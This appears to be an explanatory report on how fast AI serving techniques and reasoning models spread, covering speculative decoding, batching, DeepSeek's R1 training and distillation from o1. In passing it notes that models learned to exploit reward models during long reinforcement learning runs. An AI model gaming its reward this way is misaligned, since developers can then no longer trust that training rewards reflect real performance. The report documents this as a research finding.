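Reading the parameters from memory limits how fast a large model writes, as in the estimate of GPT-4's speed. Google researchers Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2024) explain in *Looking back at speculative decoding* that a modern chip can do hundreds of operations for each byte it reads, while a Transformer writing text needs only a few. Checking five tokens therefore takes about as long as writing one, since the chip reads the parameters once in either case.

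Speculative decoding uses this idle capacity. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them together. If p(x) is the probability that the large model gives to token x, and q(x) is the draft model's probability, each round has four steps:

1. The draft model writes k tokens, one after another.
2. The large model processes all k in a single pass, which gives its own probabilities for each of those positions and for the one after them.
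3. From left to right, the software accepts each draft token x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)).
4. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and picks a replacement at random, with probabilities proportional to max(0, p(x) − q(x)). If it accepts all k tokens, it adds one more from the large model's last set of probabilities.

Suppose only tokens A, B and C are possible. The large model gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, and the draft model gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The draft model proposes A 60% of the time, and the software keeps it in two thirds of those cases, so A comes out 40% of the time. The software keeps every proposed B and C, which adds 30% and 10%. In the remaining 20% of cases it rejects an A and replaces it with B, the only token whose probability is lower in the draft model than in the large model. B therefore comes out 50% of the time, and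 all three tokens appear as often as they would if the large model were used alone.

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022) proved in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* that the method preserves the large model's output distribution with any draft model. If the large model gives token x probability p(x) and the draft model gives it q(x), the method outputs x as an accepted guess with probability min(p(x), q(x)) and as a replacement with probability p(x) − min(p(x), q(x)), for a total of p(x). A bad draft model therefore makes the service slower but does not make its answers worse.

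The speed depends on the acceptance rate a, which is 0.8 in the example (0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1). If a is the same at every position, a round produces 1 + a + a² + … + aᵏ tokens on average, or

tokens per pass = (1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a)

With a = 0.8 and k = 4, that is about 3.4 tokens. Drafting also takes time, so if one step of the draft model takes a fraction c of the time of a large-model pass, the speedup is that number of tokens divided by 1 + kc.

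The formula can be checked against measurements in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2023). DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, took 14.1 milliseconds per token, and a 4-billion-parameter draft model took 1.8, so c, the ratio of the two times, was about 0.13. With four draft tokens and an assumed acceptance rate of 0.8, the formula predicts a speedup of 2.2. Chen's team measured 1.92 on summaries and 2.46 on code, which has more predictable stretches. Scores stayed about the same. On HumanEval, the model scored 45.1% without drafting and 47.0% with it.

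### From blockwise decoding to multi-token prediction

Much of the idea behind speculative decoding appeared in *Blockwise Parallel Decoding for Deep Autoregressive Models* (Stern, Shazeer and Uszkoreit, 2018), which added extra outputs to a translation model to guess several tokens ahead. The model then checked the guesses in parallel and kept the longest run that matched what it would have written without them. This roughly doubled the speed with no loss of quality. But the method worked only if the model always picked its most probable token, while chatbots usually pick at random according to the probabilities. Training the extra outputs also took a million more steps.

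In March 2022, *Speculative Decoding* proposed using a separate draft model, in the hope that the approach would become a standard. That November, Leviathan and colleagues contributed the acceptance rule, which extended the idea to random sampling and let developers use any small model that shared the large model's vocabulary, without training anything. Chen's team at DeepMind found the same rule independently and published it in February 2023. Two groups with the same parent company reached it within months of each other, so the idea was probably ripe for discovery by then.

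A draft model whose guesses are accepted more often doesn't always produce a larger speedup. Leviathan's team translated text with T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model, and tried three draft models. The one with 77 million parameters had 75% of its guesses accepted and made translation 3.4 times as fast. The one with 800 million parameters had 82% accepted, but it drafted so slowly that translation was only 1.7 times as fast. Even drafting from a table of which word tends to follow which made translation 1.25 times as fast.

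Later versions went back to putting the guesser inside the large model. *Medusa* (2024) added extra prediction heads to already trained models and reported speedups of 2.3 to 2.8 times. EAGLE, published the same month, trains a small add-on that reads the large model's internal vectors. In one test of a 33-billion-parameter model in the survey *Unlocking Efficiency in Large Language Model Inference* (2024), EAGLE was 2.81 times as fast as ordinary decoding, compared with 2.22 times for Medusa and 1.79 times for a separate draft model.

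DeepSeek trained the draft module together with the main model. In this method, called multi-token prediction, DeepSeek-V3 is trained to predict both the next token and the one after it, using an additional Transformer block that shares the main model's token vectors and output layer. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives an acceptance rate of 85% to 90% for the second token and a speedup of 1.8 times. With one draft token and an acceptance rate of *a*, the formula gives 1 + *a*, or 1.85 to 1.9, which is consistent with the reported speedup if drafting takes little time. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) notes that the extra block lengthens training and that DeepSeek's comparison did not account for this.

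Multi-token prediction reached DeepSeek-V3 eight months after the April 2024 paper that DeepSeek credits for the technique. The lag is a little over six years if counted from 2018, when an earlier method used extra outputs to guess several tokens ahead.

Google's own use of speculative decoding is harder to date. Leviathan and colleagues wrote in December 2024 that Google had put it into several products, including AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, but they gave no starting dates. Google may have used it internally before the 2022 paper, so the statement shows only that the lag was at most 25 months.

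### Why early users saw less speed than the papers

The papers mostly measured one request at a time. Medusa's developers mainly tested this way because they were designing for people running a model on their own computer. A commercial service processes many requests together, which leaves the chip less idle capacity for checking guesses. If the large model accepts each guess with probability a = 0.8 and checks k = 4 guesses at a time, it processes five tokens for every 3.4 it keeps, about 1.5 times the usual arithmetic. The extra arithmetic has almost no effect on speed when the chip is idle, but on a busy chip it takes capacity away from other customers.

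vLLM (2024), the serving-software project, reported this problem in October 2024. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding*, and *AgentSpec* (2026) later measured it at different batch sizes.

| Test | Light load | Heavy load |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM: Llama 3 70B, chat, separate draft model | up to 1.5× faster | 1.4× slower |
| vLLM: Llama 3 70B, summaries, guesses copied from the prompt | up to 2.8× faster | 1.8× slower |
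| Liu and colleagues: Llama 3.1 8B, math problems, EAGLE | 1.73× faster (batch of 1) | 1.21× faster (batch of 128) |
| *AgentSpec*: Qwen3 8B, coding agent, EAGLE-3 | over 2.5× faster (batch of 1) | slower (batches above 32) |

Results under heavy load differ even for models of the same size, so the point at which drafting stops helping depends on the software, the text and the drafting method. *Efficient Speculative Decoding for Llama at Scale* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B gained more from drafting at large batch sizes than at small ones, while the larger Llama 4 Maverick gained less. One possible reason is that with long texts, reading the KV cache takes so much time that the arithmetic units stay partly idle.

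Good draft models were also scarce. The draft and the large model must share a vocabulary, and vLLM's developers had trouble finding a small model that matched Llama 3. Liu and colleagues show that a draft model gives less speedup when it is slow relative to the large model. Their 1-billion-parameter draft for Llama 3 70B needed 12.5% of the large model's time per step, and the large model accepted 75% of its guesses on math problems. Their 0.6-billion-parameter draft for Qwen3-8B had 81% of its guesses accepted but needed an estimated 37.5% of the large model's time per step. With three draft tokens, the formula predicts a speedup of 2.0 for the Llama pair and 1.4 for the Qwen pair.

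The share of draft tokens a model accepts also varies with the kind of text. *DSpark* (Cheng, Yu et al., 2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter model accepted 77% of draft tokens on mathematics but only 46% in ordinary chat. A company whose customers mostly chat would therefore have gained less from speculative decoding than the math and code results suggested.

### Software support and the models of 2026

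A serving program needs substantial changes before it can use speculative decoding. vLLM's developers had to change the scheduler so that a request could advance by several tokens at once, and the memory manager so that it could hold two models' KV caches. According to *Up to 3.55x Faster*, by the vLLM contributor tomasruizt, a lecture in June 2024 already described vLLM's first implementation. The project later rewrote its core, and tomasruizt added drafting with a separate model to the new version. By July 2025, about four months after the EAGLE-3 paper, Red Hat (2025) had published instructions for using EAGLE-3 in vLLM. That December, vLLM (2025) released new tools for training draft models, which made it much easier to find one.

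Nvidia's serving library, TensorRT-LLM, also supports drafting. Nvidia advertises up to 15 times the throughput for gpt-oss-120b with DFlash, which guesses a whole block of tokens at once. This figure applies when each user gets 500 to 600 tokens per second, a speed ordinary decoding can probably reach only by serving very few users. With a single request, DFlash slightly more than doubled the speed.

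DeepSeek's DSpark method, published in July 2026, addresses the problem of busy chips. It also guesses a block of tokens at once. Guessing tokens independently can mix two good continuations, such as "of course" and "no problem", into "of problem", so a small extra step adjusts each guess to the token before it. DSpark estimates how likely each guess is to pass the main model's check. The scheduler ranks the guesses of all waiting requests by this probability and adds them to the batch as long as doing so raises the expected number of tokens per second. It therefore checks longer drafts when the service is quiet than when it is busy.

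Cheng and colleagues tested DSpark on live traffic to DeepSeek-V4. Compared with DeepSeek's earlier method of drafting one token, DSpark generated each user's text 60% to 85% faster on the smaller V4 model and 57% to 78% faster on the larger one, at the same total throughput. These are the company's own figures, but they come from a busy service, a setting the early papers did not test.

Others adopted DSpark quickly. Liquid AI, a smaller developer, released a DSpark version of its own model on 20 August 2026 and reported speedups of up to 3.2 times in *Up to 3.2x Faster Inference with LFM2.5-DSpark* (2026). Three days later, vLLM (2026) published tests of DSpark and four other drafting methods on models from Google, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax. The gains varied with the model and the kind of text.

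Other developers now release the guesser with the model or soon after it. Z.ai's GLM-5, from February 2026, trains three prediction layers that share one set of parameters. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that the model accepted 2.76 tokens per round in Z.ai's own test, against 2.55 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Google released Gemma 4 without a guesser on 2 April 2026, and some users complained that it was slow. XDA Developers blamed the missing prediction heads, according to Mynavi News' *「Gemma 4」の推論速度を最大3倍に、GoogleがMTPドラフターを公開* (2026). On 5 May, Lacombe and Grootendorst (2026) announced Google's draft models for Gemma 4, with a claimed speedup of up to three times. In June, Cohen and Ramanovich's *Accelerating Gemini Nano models on Pixel with frozen Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) described adding prediction heads to Google's finished phone models without changing the models themselves.

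### Batching, paged memory, cached prefixes and split machines

Speculative decoding mainly shortens the wait for each user. Other serving methods let the same chips handle more users.

**Continuous batching** keeps a batch full by letting a waiting request replace a finished one after any step. Early servers ran each batch until its longest answer was complete, and only then accepted new requests. If four answers need 20, 50, 100 and 400 tokens, such a batch runs for 400 steps and produces 570 tokens, or 36% of the 1,600 it has room for. Researchers at Seoul National University and FriendliAI introduced continuous batching in July 2022 with a serving system called Orca. On a model the size of GPT-3, they reported 36.9 times the throughput of an Nvidia library at the same response time. vLLM had the method when it came out in June 2023, and Liu and colleagues list it among the program's default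 settings.

**Paged memory** was vLLM's own contribution. Earlier programs reserved enough memory for the longest answer a request might produce. In the Llama 2 example, with a cache of 10.7 gigabytes for 4,096 tokens, a conversation of 500 tokens would reserve the whole cache but use only 1.3 gigabytes. vLLM divides the cache into small blocks, typically of 16 tokens, and assigns them as the text grows, much as an operating system assigns memory to programs. The same conversation then takes up 32 blocks, enough for 512 tokens. vLLM's developers at Berkeley found that only about 20% to 38% of the reserved memory in earlier systems held useful data, and they reported two to four times the throughput of those systems. They released the program in June 2023, so outsiders could use the method before the paper came out in September. Mistral supplied code to run Mixtral on vLLM that December.

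**Prefix caching** reuses the work of processing text that several requests begin with. Requests to a customer-service bot may all begin with the same 10,000 tokens of instructions, and the keys and values for those tokens are the same each time. vLLM's 2023 paper described sharing them between requests. Google began selling this in its Gemini service in June 2024, followed by DeepSeek and Anthropic in August and OpenAI in October. Anthropic charged 25% more than usual to store a prefix and 90% less for each reuse, so reading the same prefix in ten requests would cost as much as 1.25 + 9 × 0.1 = 2.15 ordinary readings, a saving of 78%. OpenAI charged half price for reused tokens and nothing for storage. The launch dates show only when the discounts began, and the providers may have used the technique earlier.

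**Split serving** reads the prompt on one machine and writes the answer on another. Reading processes thousands of tokens at once and keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy, while writing spends most of its time waiting for memory. If both run on the same chip, one customer's long prompt can delay other customers' answers. With split serving, the first machine reads the prompt and sends the resulting KV cache to the second. At 208 KiB per token, as in the 33-billion-parameter model described earlier, a 10,000-token prompt produces a cache of about 2.1 gigabytes, which a 400-gigabit-per-second network transfers in roughly 0.04 seconds.

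In November 2023, Microsoft and University of Washington researchers proposed Splitwise, which processes prompts and generates output on separate machines. They estimated 1.4 times the throughput at 20% lower cost. About seven months later, in mid-2024, Moonshot described the split system behind its Kimi chatbot. In March 2025, Nvidia released Dynamo, an open-source program that supports split serving. Cheng and colleagues assume split serving in their explanation of DeepSeek-V4's scheduler.

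### Are these the shortest lags?

The delays for serving methods are short, but not the shortest. Continuous batching took 11 months to reach vLLM, prefix caching nine months to reach Google's price list, and split serving about seven months to reach Moonshot's published design. Meta adopted grouped-query attention in two months, even though that required a new training run. FlashAttention took about nine months to influence LLaMA's code, no longer than most serving methods took to be adopted.

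The dates given for serving methods are mostly the latest possible dates of adoption, as with other techniques inside closed models. OpenAI or Google may have used some form of continuous batching before the Orca paper. The true lags may therefore be shorter than those for architectural changes, but this can't be confirmed from the public record.

The incentive to adopt also differs between methods. Continuous batching and paged memory let a company serve more customers with the chips it already has, so the savings are immediate. The case for speculative decoding is weaker. Leviathan and colleagues argue that it reduces the number of machines needed for the same traffic, but *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) describes a slight loss of throughput in exchange for faster answers. A company short of chips in 2023 therefore had a good reason to delay adopting it, even though it requires no retraining.

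| Technique | Published | First use by a leading developer | Default use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous batching | Jul 2022 | unknown | in vLLM from Jun 2023 |
| Speculative decoding | Nov 2022 | Google, by Dec 2024 | in vLLM by Jun 2024, as an option |
| Paged KV memory | Jun 2023 | Mistral's code for Mixtral, Dec 2023 | in vLLM from Jun 2023 |
| Prefix caching | Sep 2023 | Google, by Jun 2024 | by Oct 2024 for large commercial services |
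| Split serving | Nov 2023 | Moonshot, by mid-2024 | unclear |
| Multi-token prediction | Apr 2024 | DeepSeek-V3, Dec 2024 | common in large open-weight models by 2026 |

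## How fast rivals reproduced reasoning models

Developers could read papers on speculative decoding, LoRA and human-feedback training before deciding whether to use them, but reasoning models began as a product. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained with reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI did not publish the training method, so rivals had to work it out themselves. DeepSeek claimed to match o1-preview on two mathematics tests 69 days after its release, and at 130 days it published the weights and method of a model comparable to the full o1.

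### Counting from 12 September 2024

| Model | Released | Days after o1-preview | What outsiders got |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview | 20 Nov 2024 | 69 | a chat service |
| QwQ-32B-Preview (Alibaba) | 27 Nov 2024 | 76 | weights |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (Google) | 19 Dec 2024 | 98 | an experimental service |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 Jan 2025 | 130 | weights and method |
| Kimi k1.5 (Moonshot) | 20 Jan 2025 | 130 | method |
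| Grok 3 (xAI) | 17 Feb 2025 | 158 | a beta service |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 24 Feb 2025 | 165 | a commercial service |

The first three entries were previews. In November DeepSeek advertised "o1-preview-level performance" on AIME, a qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad, and MATH, a set of competition problems. According to *Reasoning Revealed*, R1-Lite-Preview scored 52.5% on AIME against 44.6% for o1-preview, and 91.6% against 85.5% on MATH. The 2024 AIME has 30 problems, so the lead there was two or three problems. R1-Lite-Preview trailed o1-preview on graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond), on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and on logic puzzles. According to Maginative's *Chinese AI Lab DeepSeek Challenges OpenAI with New Reasoning Model* (2024), DeepSeek had not yet released a model card or training details. A commenter in the forum thread *DeepSeek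 beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights* mocked people who were already saying that DeepSeek had caught up.

Anyone could download Alibaba's QwQ, which Willison (2024) called "clearly inspired" by o1. But Alibaba published no research paper with it, according to ETCentric's *Qwen with Questions* (2024), so outsiders could run the model without learning how to train one. *QwQ-32B-Preview* (2024), a page by the hosting company DeepInfra, lists scores of 50.0% on AIME, above o1-preview's, and 65.2% on GPQA, below o1-preview's 73.3%.

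Google's model was also experimental at first. It used techniques pioneered by o1, according to Albergotti (2024) in *Google unveils its first Gemini 2.0 'reasoning' AI model*. The version that narrowed the gap with o1 and R1 came on 21 January, according to *Gemini Thinks Faster*. xAI launched Grok 3 in a livestream late on 17 February, according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk's xAI unveils Grok-3 with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2025). xAI's own announcement, *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), is dated two days later.

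The best single figure for the replication lag is probably 130 days, because R1 was the first rival to match the full o1 with downloadable weights and a described method. The 69 days apply only to the weaker o1-preview and to two tests. OpenAI published scores for the full o1 on the same September day (74.4% on AIME) but didn't release that model until early December. Counting from that release gives a lag of only about six and a half weeks.

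All these figures understate OpenAI's lead, because OpenAI had the method before it released a product. Reuters reported in November 2023 that an OpenAI project called Q\* could solve school-level mathematics problems, and in July 2024 that the project had been renamed Strawberry. On the day OpenAI released o1, Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, identified the new models as the ones rumoured under that code name. If the reports are right, R1 came at least 14 months after OpenAI's first results.

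### Learning from answers that a program can check

Human-feedback training depends on a reward model, which a language model can learn to exploit. Some tasks don't need a reward model, because a program can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution or run code against tests. The language model can then train for thousands of steps against a reward that is hard to exploit.

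DeepSeek tried this in its plainest form with R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company took DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model fresh from pre-training, and skipped the usual fine-tuning on written examples. Each training step then went as follows:

1. The model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. A short template told it to reason first and then answer, and to mark where each part began and ended.
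2. A program rewarded each answer for being correct and for following the format. It did not judge the reasoning.
3. The training software compared each answer's reward with those of the other 15 answers to the same question.
4. It then made the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The last two steps are group-relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek had published in February 2024. For a group of G answers with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

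Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where std is the standard deviation. Training then maximizes

J = (1/G) Σ [min(uᵢAᵢ, clip(uᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ) − βDᵢ]

Here uᵢ is the probability that the model now gives answer i, divided by the probability it gave when it wrote the answer. The clip function keeps this ratio within a fixed range, so the model gains nothing by making a good answer more than 1 + ε times as likely in one round. Dᵢ is a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. With v as the reference copy's probability for the answer divided by the current model's, the penalty is

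D = v − log v − 1

which is zero when the two agree. DeepSeek set β to only 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the model could move a long way over the whole run.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and get a reward of 1, while the other 12 get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If 15 are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 0.26 and the wrong one has an advantage of −3.87. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every answer has the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question.

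The method therefore needs a model that already solves some hard problems by luck. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, only 15% of groups of 16 attempts contain a correct answer. At 15.6%, R1-Zero's AIME score at the start of training, 93% of groups do.

PPO, the older algorithm, trains a second network to predict the final reward from a partial answer, instead of comparing answers within a group. This network is about as large as the language model, and its prediction is difficult when the model may correct an error a thousand words later. GRPO saves the memory and computing that the second network uses, but it does not seem to have been essential. In DeepSeek's comparison on a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did much worse than GRPO with a common default setting but nearly as well after careful tuning.

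R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or to 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of 16 answers. Its answers got longer throughout training, and words that signal checking, such as "verify" and "mistake", became five to seven times as frequent. DeepSeek presents this as behaviour that emerged without being taught. The word "wait" became common only after step 8,000, which DeepSeek offers as an example of a sudden "aha moment". But DeepSeek also doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, and both accuracy and length jumped at that step, so the higher limit may explain some of the sudden change.

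### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was a poor product. It mixed Chinese and English in one chain of thought, and it scored only 46.6% on IF-Eval, a test of following instructions. DeepSeek built R1 from the same base model in four stages:

1. **Examples.** DeepSeek collected correct R1-Zero answers to a few thousand questions. People rewrote some of them in a conversational style, and DeepSeek-V3 rewrote more in the same way. DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on the result.
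2. **Reinforcement learning on reasoning.** The rewards were the same as for R1-Zero, plus one for the share of words in the user's language.
3. **More examples.** The model from the second stage answered a large set of questions, and DeepSeek kept the correct, readable answers. These came to about 600,000, to which it added 200,000 examples of other work, such as writing and translation, for another round of fine-tuning.
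4. **Reinforcement learning on everything.** This stage lasted 1,700 steps. Reward models for helpfulness and safety took part only in the last 400, because the model began to exploit them when training went on for longer.

According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey later updated to include R1, the preference rewards can be used only at the end, once the earlier stages have made the reasoning robust. The scores at each stage suggest that the reasoning was fragile before then. AIME accuracy fell from R1-Zero's 77.9% to 59.0% after the first stage and recovered to 74.0% after the second.

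| Test | R1-Zero | R1 | o1 (December 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (%) | 77.9 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 (%) | 95.9 | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (%) | 75.8 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| Codeforces (competitive programming rating) | 1,444 | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs, %) | 43.2 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing, %) | 12.2 | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions, %) | 30.3 | 30.1 | 47.0 |

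R1 tied with o1 on mathematics and competitive programming but trailed it on science, code editing and factual knowledge. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China, so the two models were not tested under identical conditions. On 24 January 2025, R1 shared first place with o1 and a Google model on Chatbot Arena, an independent ranking based on public votes between anonymous answers, after a correction for answer style.

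R1 was also far cheaper to use, at $2.19 per million output tokens compared with $60 for o1, according to VentureBeat's *Open source DeepSeek R1 uses pure reinforcement learning to match OpenAI o1*.

A later version of the R1 paper gives the training cost. At an assumed rent of $2 per hour for each of Nvidia's H800 chips, the total was $294,000:

- R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU-hours ($202,000).
- Creating the fine-tuning examples took 5,000 ($10,000).
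- R1 took 41,000 ($82,000).

The figure leaves out the pre-training of DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek's trials on a 30-billion-parameter model, and salaries. Even so, computing time can't explain the 130 days, because the two main runs used 512 chips for about 278 hours, less than 12 days. The rest of the time went to finding the method, building the software and, perhaps, waiting for a base model, since DeepSeek-V3 came out only 25 days before R1.

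### How independent were the reproductions?

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gave rivals a starting point. It disclosed that OpenAI had used large-scale reinforcement learning on the chain of thought. Its plots showed AIME accuracy rising steadily with more computing power, both for training and for thinking time. It also included several complete chains of thought. OpenAI did not publish the algorithm, the rewards or the data, and it hid the raw reasoning from o1's users, partly for "competitive advantage". In a talk posted by OpenAI on 4 October, three of the developers described how the model splits problems into smaller steps and corrects its errors.

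This showed that the approach worked but not how to do it, and some researchers guessed wrong. A group based mainly at Shanghai Jiao Tong University first tried to rebuild o1 with tree search, in which software explores many partial solutions and combines the promising ones into training examples. DeepSeek and Moonshot both reported in January that they had not needed tree search, and neither used a reward model that scores individual steps. Both companies had a similar, simpler recipe by the same day, which suggests that any strong laboratory could have made the approach work if it had decided to pursue it.

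DeepSeek had also been working in this direction before o1 appeared. Seven months before o1-preview, it published GRPO, a method it used to train a mathematics model. The R1 paper's contribution list credits Junxiao Song, who invented GRPO, with also introducing rule-based rewards for mathematics. DeepSeek probably concluded from o1's release that its existing work deserved far more computing power. If so, 130 days is how long a well-prepared rival took to finish.

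#### Distillation from o1

A rival can also skip the reinforcement learning and train on the other model's answers, which is called distillation. The Shanghai group did this next in *O1 Replication Journey* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2024), collecting tens of thousands of long solutions from OpenAI's o1 models through the public interface. OpenAI hides the raw reasoning, so the group had to word its requests to make the models write their thinking into the answer. It then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-72B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, first on ordinary solutions that GPT-4o mini had expanded and then on the o1 solutions.

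The preprint came out on 25 November 2024, 74 days after o1-preview.

| Model | AIME 2024 (problems solved) | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled 72-billion-parameter model | 13 of 30 | 87.2 |
| o1-preview | 12 of 30 | 85.5 |
| o1-mini | 21 of 30 | 90.0 |

Huang and colleagues say that their model outperforms o1-preview on AIME, but the difference is a single problem. OpenAI's average for o1-preview, 44.6%, corresponds to 13.4 problems, so it is fairer to call the result a tie. That is still remarkable for such a simple method. The gap to o1-mini fits their warning that distillation limits a model to what its teacher can do.

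Huang's team also wrote that undisclosed distillation was widespread among the claimed reproductions of o1. If so, some of the short lags in the timeline measure how fast a company can collect answers from another company's model, and are weak evidence of how fast a rival could reproduce a model it had no access to.

#### OpenAI's allegations and DeepSeek's answer

OpenAI told the Financial Times in late January 2025 that it had seen some evidence of distillation by DeepSeek, which would break OpenAI's terms of use, but it did not publish the evidence. DeepSeek responded in the later version of the R1 paper, and Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* also quotes the response. DeepSeek says it pre-trained DeepSeek-V3-Base only on web pages and e-books. It admits that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, from which the base model may have learned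 indirectly, but says it did not deliberately include synthetic data from OpenAI in the final phase of pre-training.

The answer is credible, but it covers only pre-training. DeepSeek gives July 2024 as the cutoff for the base model's data, two months before o1-preview came out, so any OpenAI text in it came from older models. R1-Zero then learned only from rewards, with no written solutions to copy, and its AIME score increased fivefold. R1 itself, however, also learned from examples reused from DeepSeek-V3's fine-tuning, and DeepSeek is less clear about where those examples came from. OpenAI's older models may therefore have helped with R1's general knowledge and writing, but there is much less reason to think that R1's reasoning came from o1.

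The accusations became more specific in 2026. In February, OpenAI told a US House committee that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had used third-party services to evade its access restrictions. Later that month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with these companies and have argued for tighter limits on China's access to AI, so their figures need outside confirmation. The accusations also concern later models than R1. But even 150,000 exchanges would be useful, given what Huang's team achieved with tens of thousands.

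DeepSeek (2025) released R1 under the MIT License, which permits almost any use, and explicitly allowed customers to distill it by training other models on its outputs. It also fine-tuned six smaller Qwen and Llama models on the 800,000 examples from R1's third stage. According to DeepSeek, the two largest, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, matched o1-mini.

### From scratchpads to o1

The 130 days begin with a finished product. The ideas behind it are much older, and counting from them gives a very different lag.

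In November 2021 Maxwell Nye and colleagues, mostly at Google, trained language models to write intermediate steps on a "scratchpad" before giving an answer. This helped with long additions and with predicting the output of short programs. A Transformer does a fixed amount of computation per token, so writing more tokens lets it do more computation on a problem. But the models needed training examples with the steps written out.

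In January 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google introduced chain-of-thought prompting, which got models to reason step by step without further training. They put eight worked solutions in the prompt, and Google's PaLM then solved 57% of the math word problems in GSM8K, up from 18%. Small models hardly benefited, which suggested that large ones had already picked up step-by-step reasoning in pre-training. A few months later Takeshi Kojima's team got a similar effect just by adding the words "Let's think step by step" to the prompt.

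STaR, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues at Stanford and Google published in March 2022, turned this reasoning into training data. The model tried many questions, and the researchers kept the solutions that ended in the right answer, fine-tuned the model on them and repeated the process. When the model failed, they showed it the right answer and asked for a justification. GPT-J trained this way scored 72.5% on a common-sense test, almost as high as a fine-tuned GPT-3 about 30 times its size. The third stage of R1's training applies the same idea at a much larger scale. But STaR makes little use of failed attempts, while GRPO uses them to make similar answers less likely.

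OpenAI itself published step-by-step verification in May 2023. Hunter Lightman's team collected about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps in mathematical solutions and trained a reward model on them. When used to choose the best of many attempts at each problem, this model picked a correct solution 78.2% of the time, against 72.4% for a reward model trained only on final answers. The team did not use the rewards to train the language model that wrote the solutions.

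OpenAI's addition in o1 was reinforcement learning at a large scale, which let the model develop its own way of reasoning over thousands of tokens. The time from each idea to o1-preview was:

| Idea | Published | Months to o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Scratchpads | Nov 2021 | 33 |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Jan 2022 | 31 |
| STaR | Mar 2022 | 29 |
| Step-by-step verification | May 2023 | 15 |

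Scratchpads are the fairest starting point for chain of thought, and STaR is the fairest for training a model on its own checked answers. Step-by-step verification may not belong in the lineage of reasoning models. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether o1 used it, and DeepSeek avoided it because it found that reward models of any kind could be exploited during long training.

The delay of two and a half to three years most likely had the same cause as the delay for human-feedback training, which is that base models were not yet good enough. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers teaches a model nothing if it never finds a correct one, and the open models of 2022 rarely solved hard problems. DeepSeek says its base model had seen a large amount of mathematics, code and worked reasoning in pre-training, so it could produce plausible attempts for reinforcement learning to select from. By September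 2024 several companies had base models of that quality. OpenAI had to wait for such models or build them, while its rivals could apply the method to models they already had, as had happened with chatbots after ChatGPT.

### o3 and the coding models

The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI had just introduced its next reasoning model, o3, when DeepSeek released R1. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. DeepSeek's updated R1, which the company dates to 28 May 2025, scored 87.5% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics exam, against 88.9% for o3, and DeepSeek described it as "approaching" o3 overall. The update came 159 days after o3's announcement and 42 days after its release. The 159-day figure is closer to DeepSeek's actual lag, because OpenAI already had o3 when it announced the model.

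Some rivals caught up even faster. Grok 3 beat o3-mini on mathematics, science and coding tests 17 days after OpenAI released o3-mini, but *Grok 3 Scales Up* reports that xAI used a large, unspecified amount of computing per answer. Alibaba released QwQ-32B 44 days after R1, and Willison (2025) quotes Alibaba's claim that the model performs comparably to R1 with about one twentieth of the parameters.

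In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores on a harder mathematics test, that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Willison reported that DeepSeek published the weights of DeepSeekMath-V2 in November and said the model had also reached a gold-medal score on the 2025 problems. The lag was about four months, close to R1's, but DeepSeek's model had easier conditions because the problems had by then been public for months.

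Reasoning models that write software were harder to reproduce than those that solve equations. Checking a mathematics answer takes a fraction of a second, but checking a bug fix means running the software's tests. DeepSeek says these slow checks kept it from using much reinforcement learning on software engineering for R1. R1 matched o1 at mathematics but scored 49.2% on SWE-bench Verified, below the 50.8% of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model.

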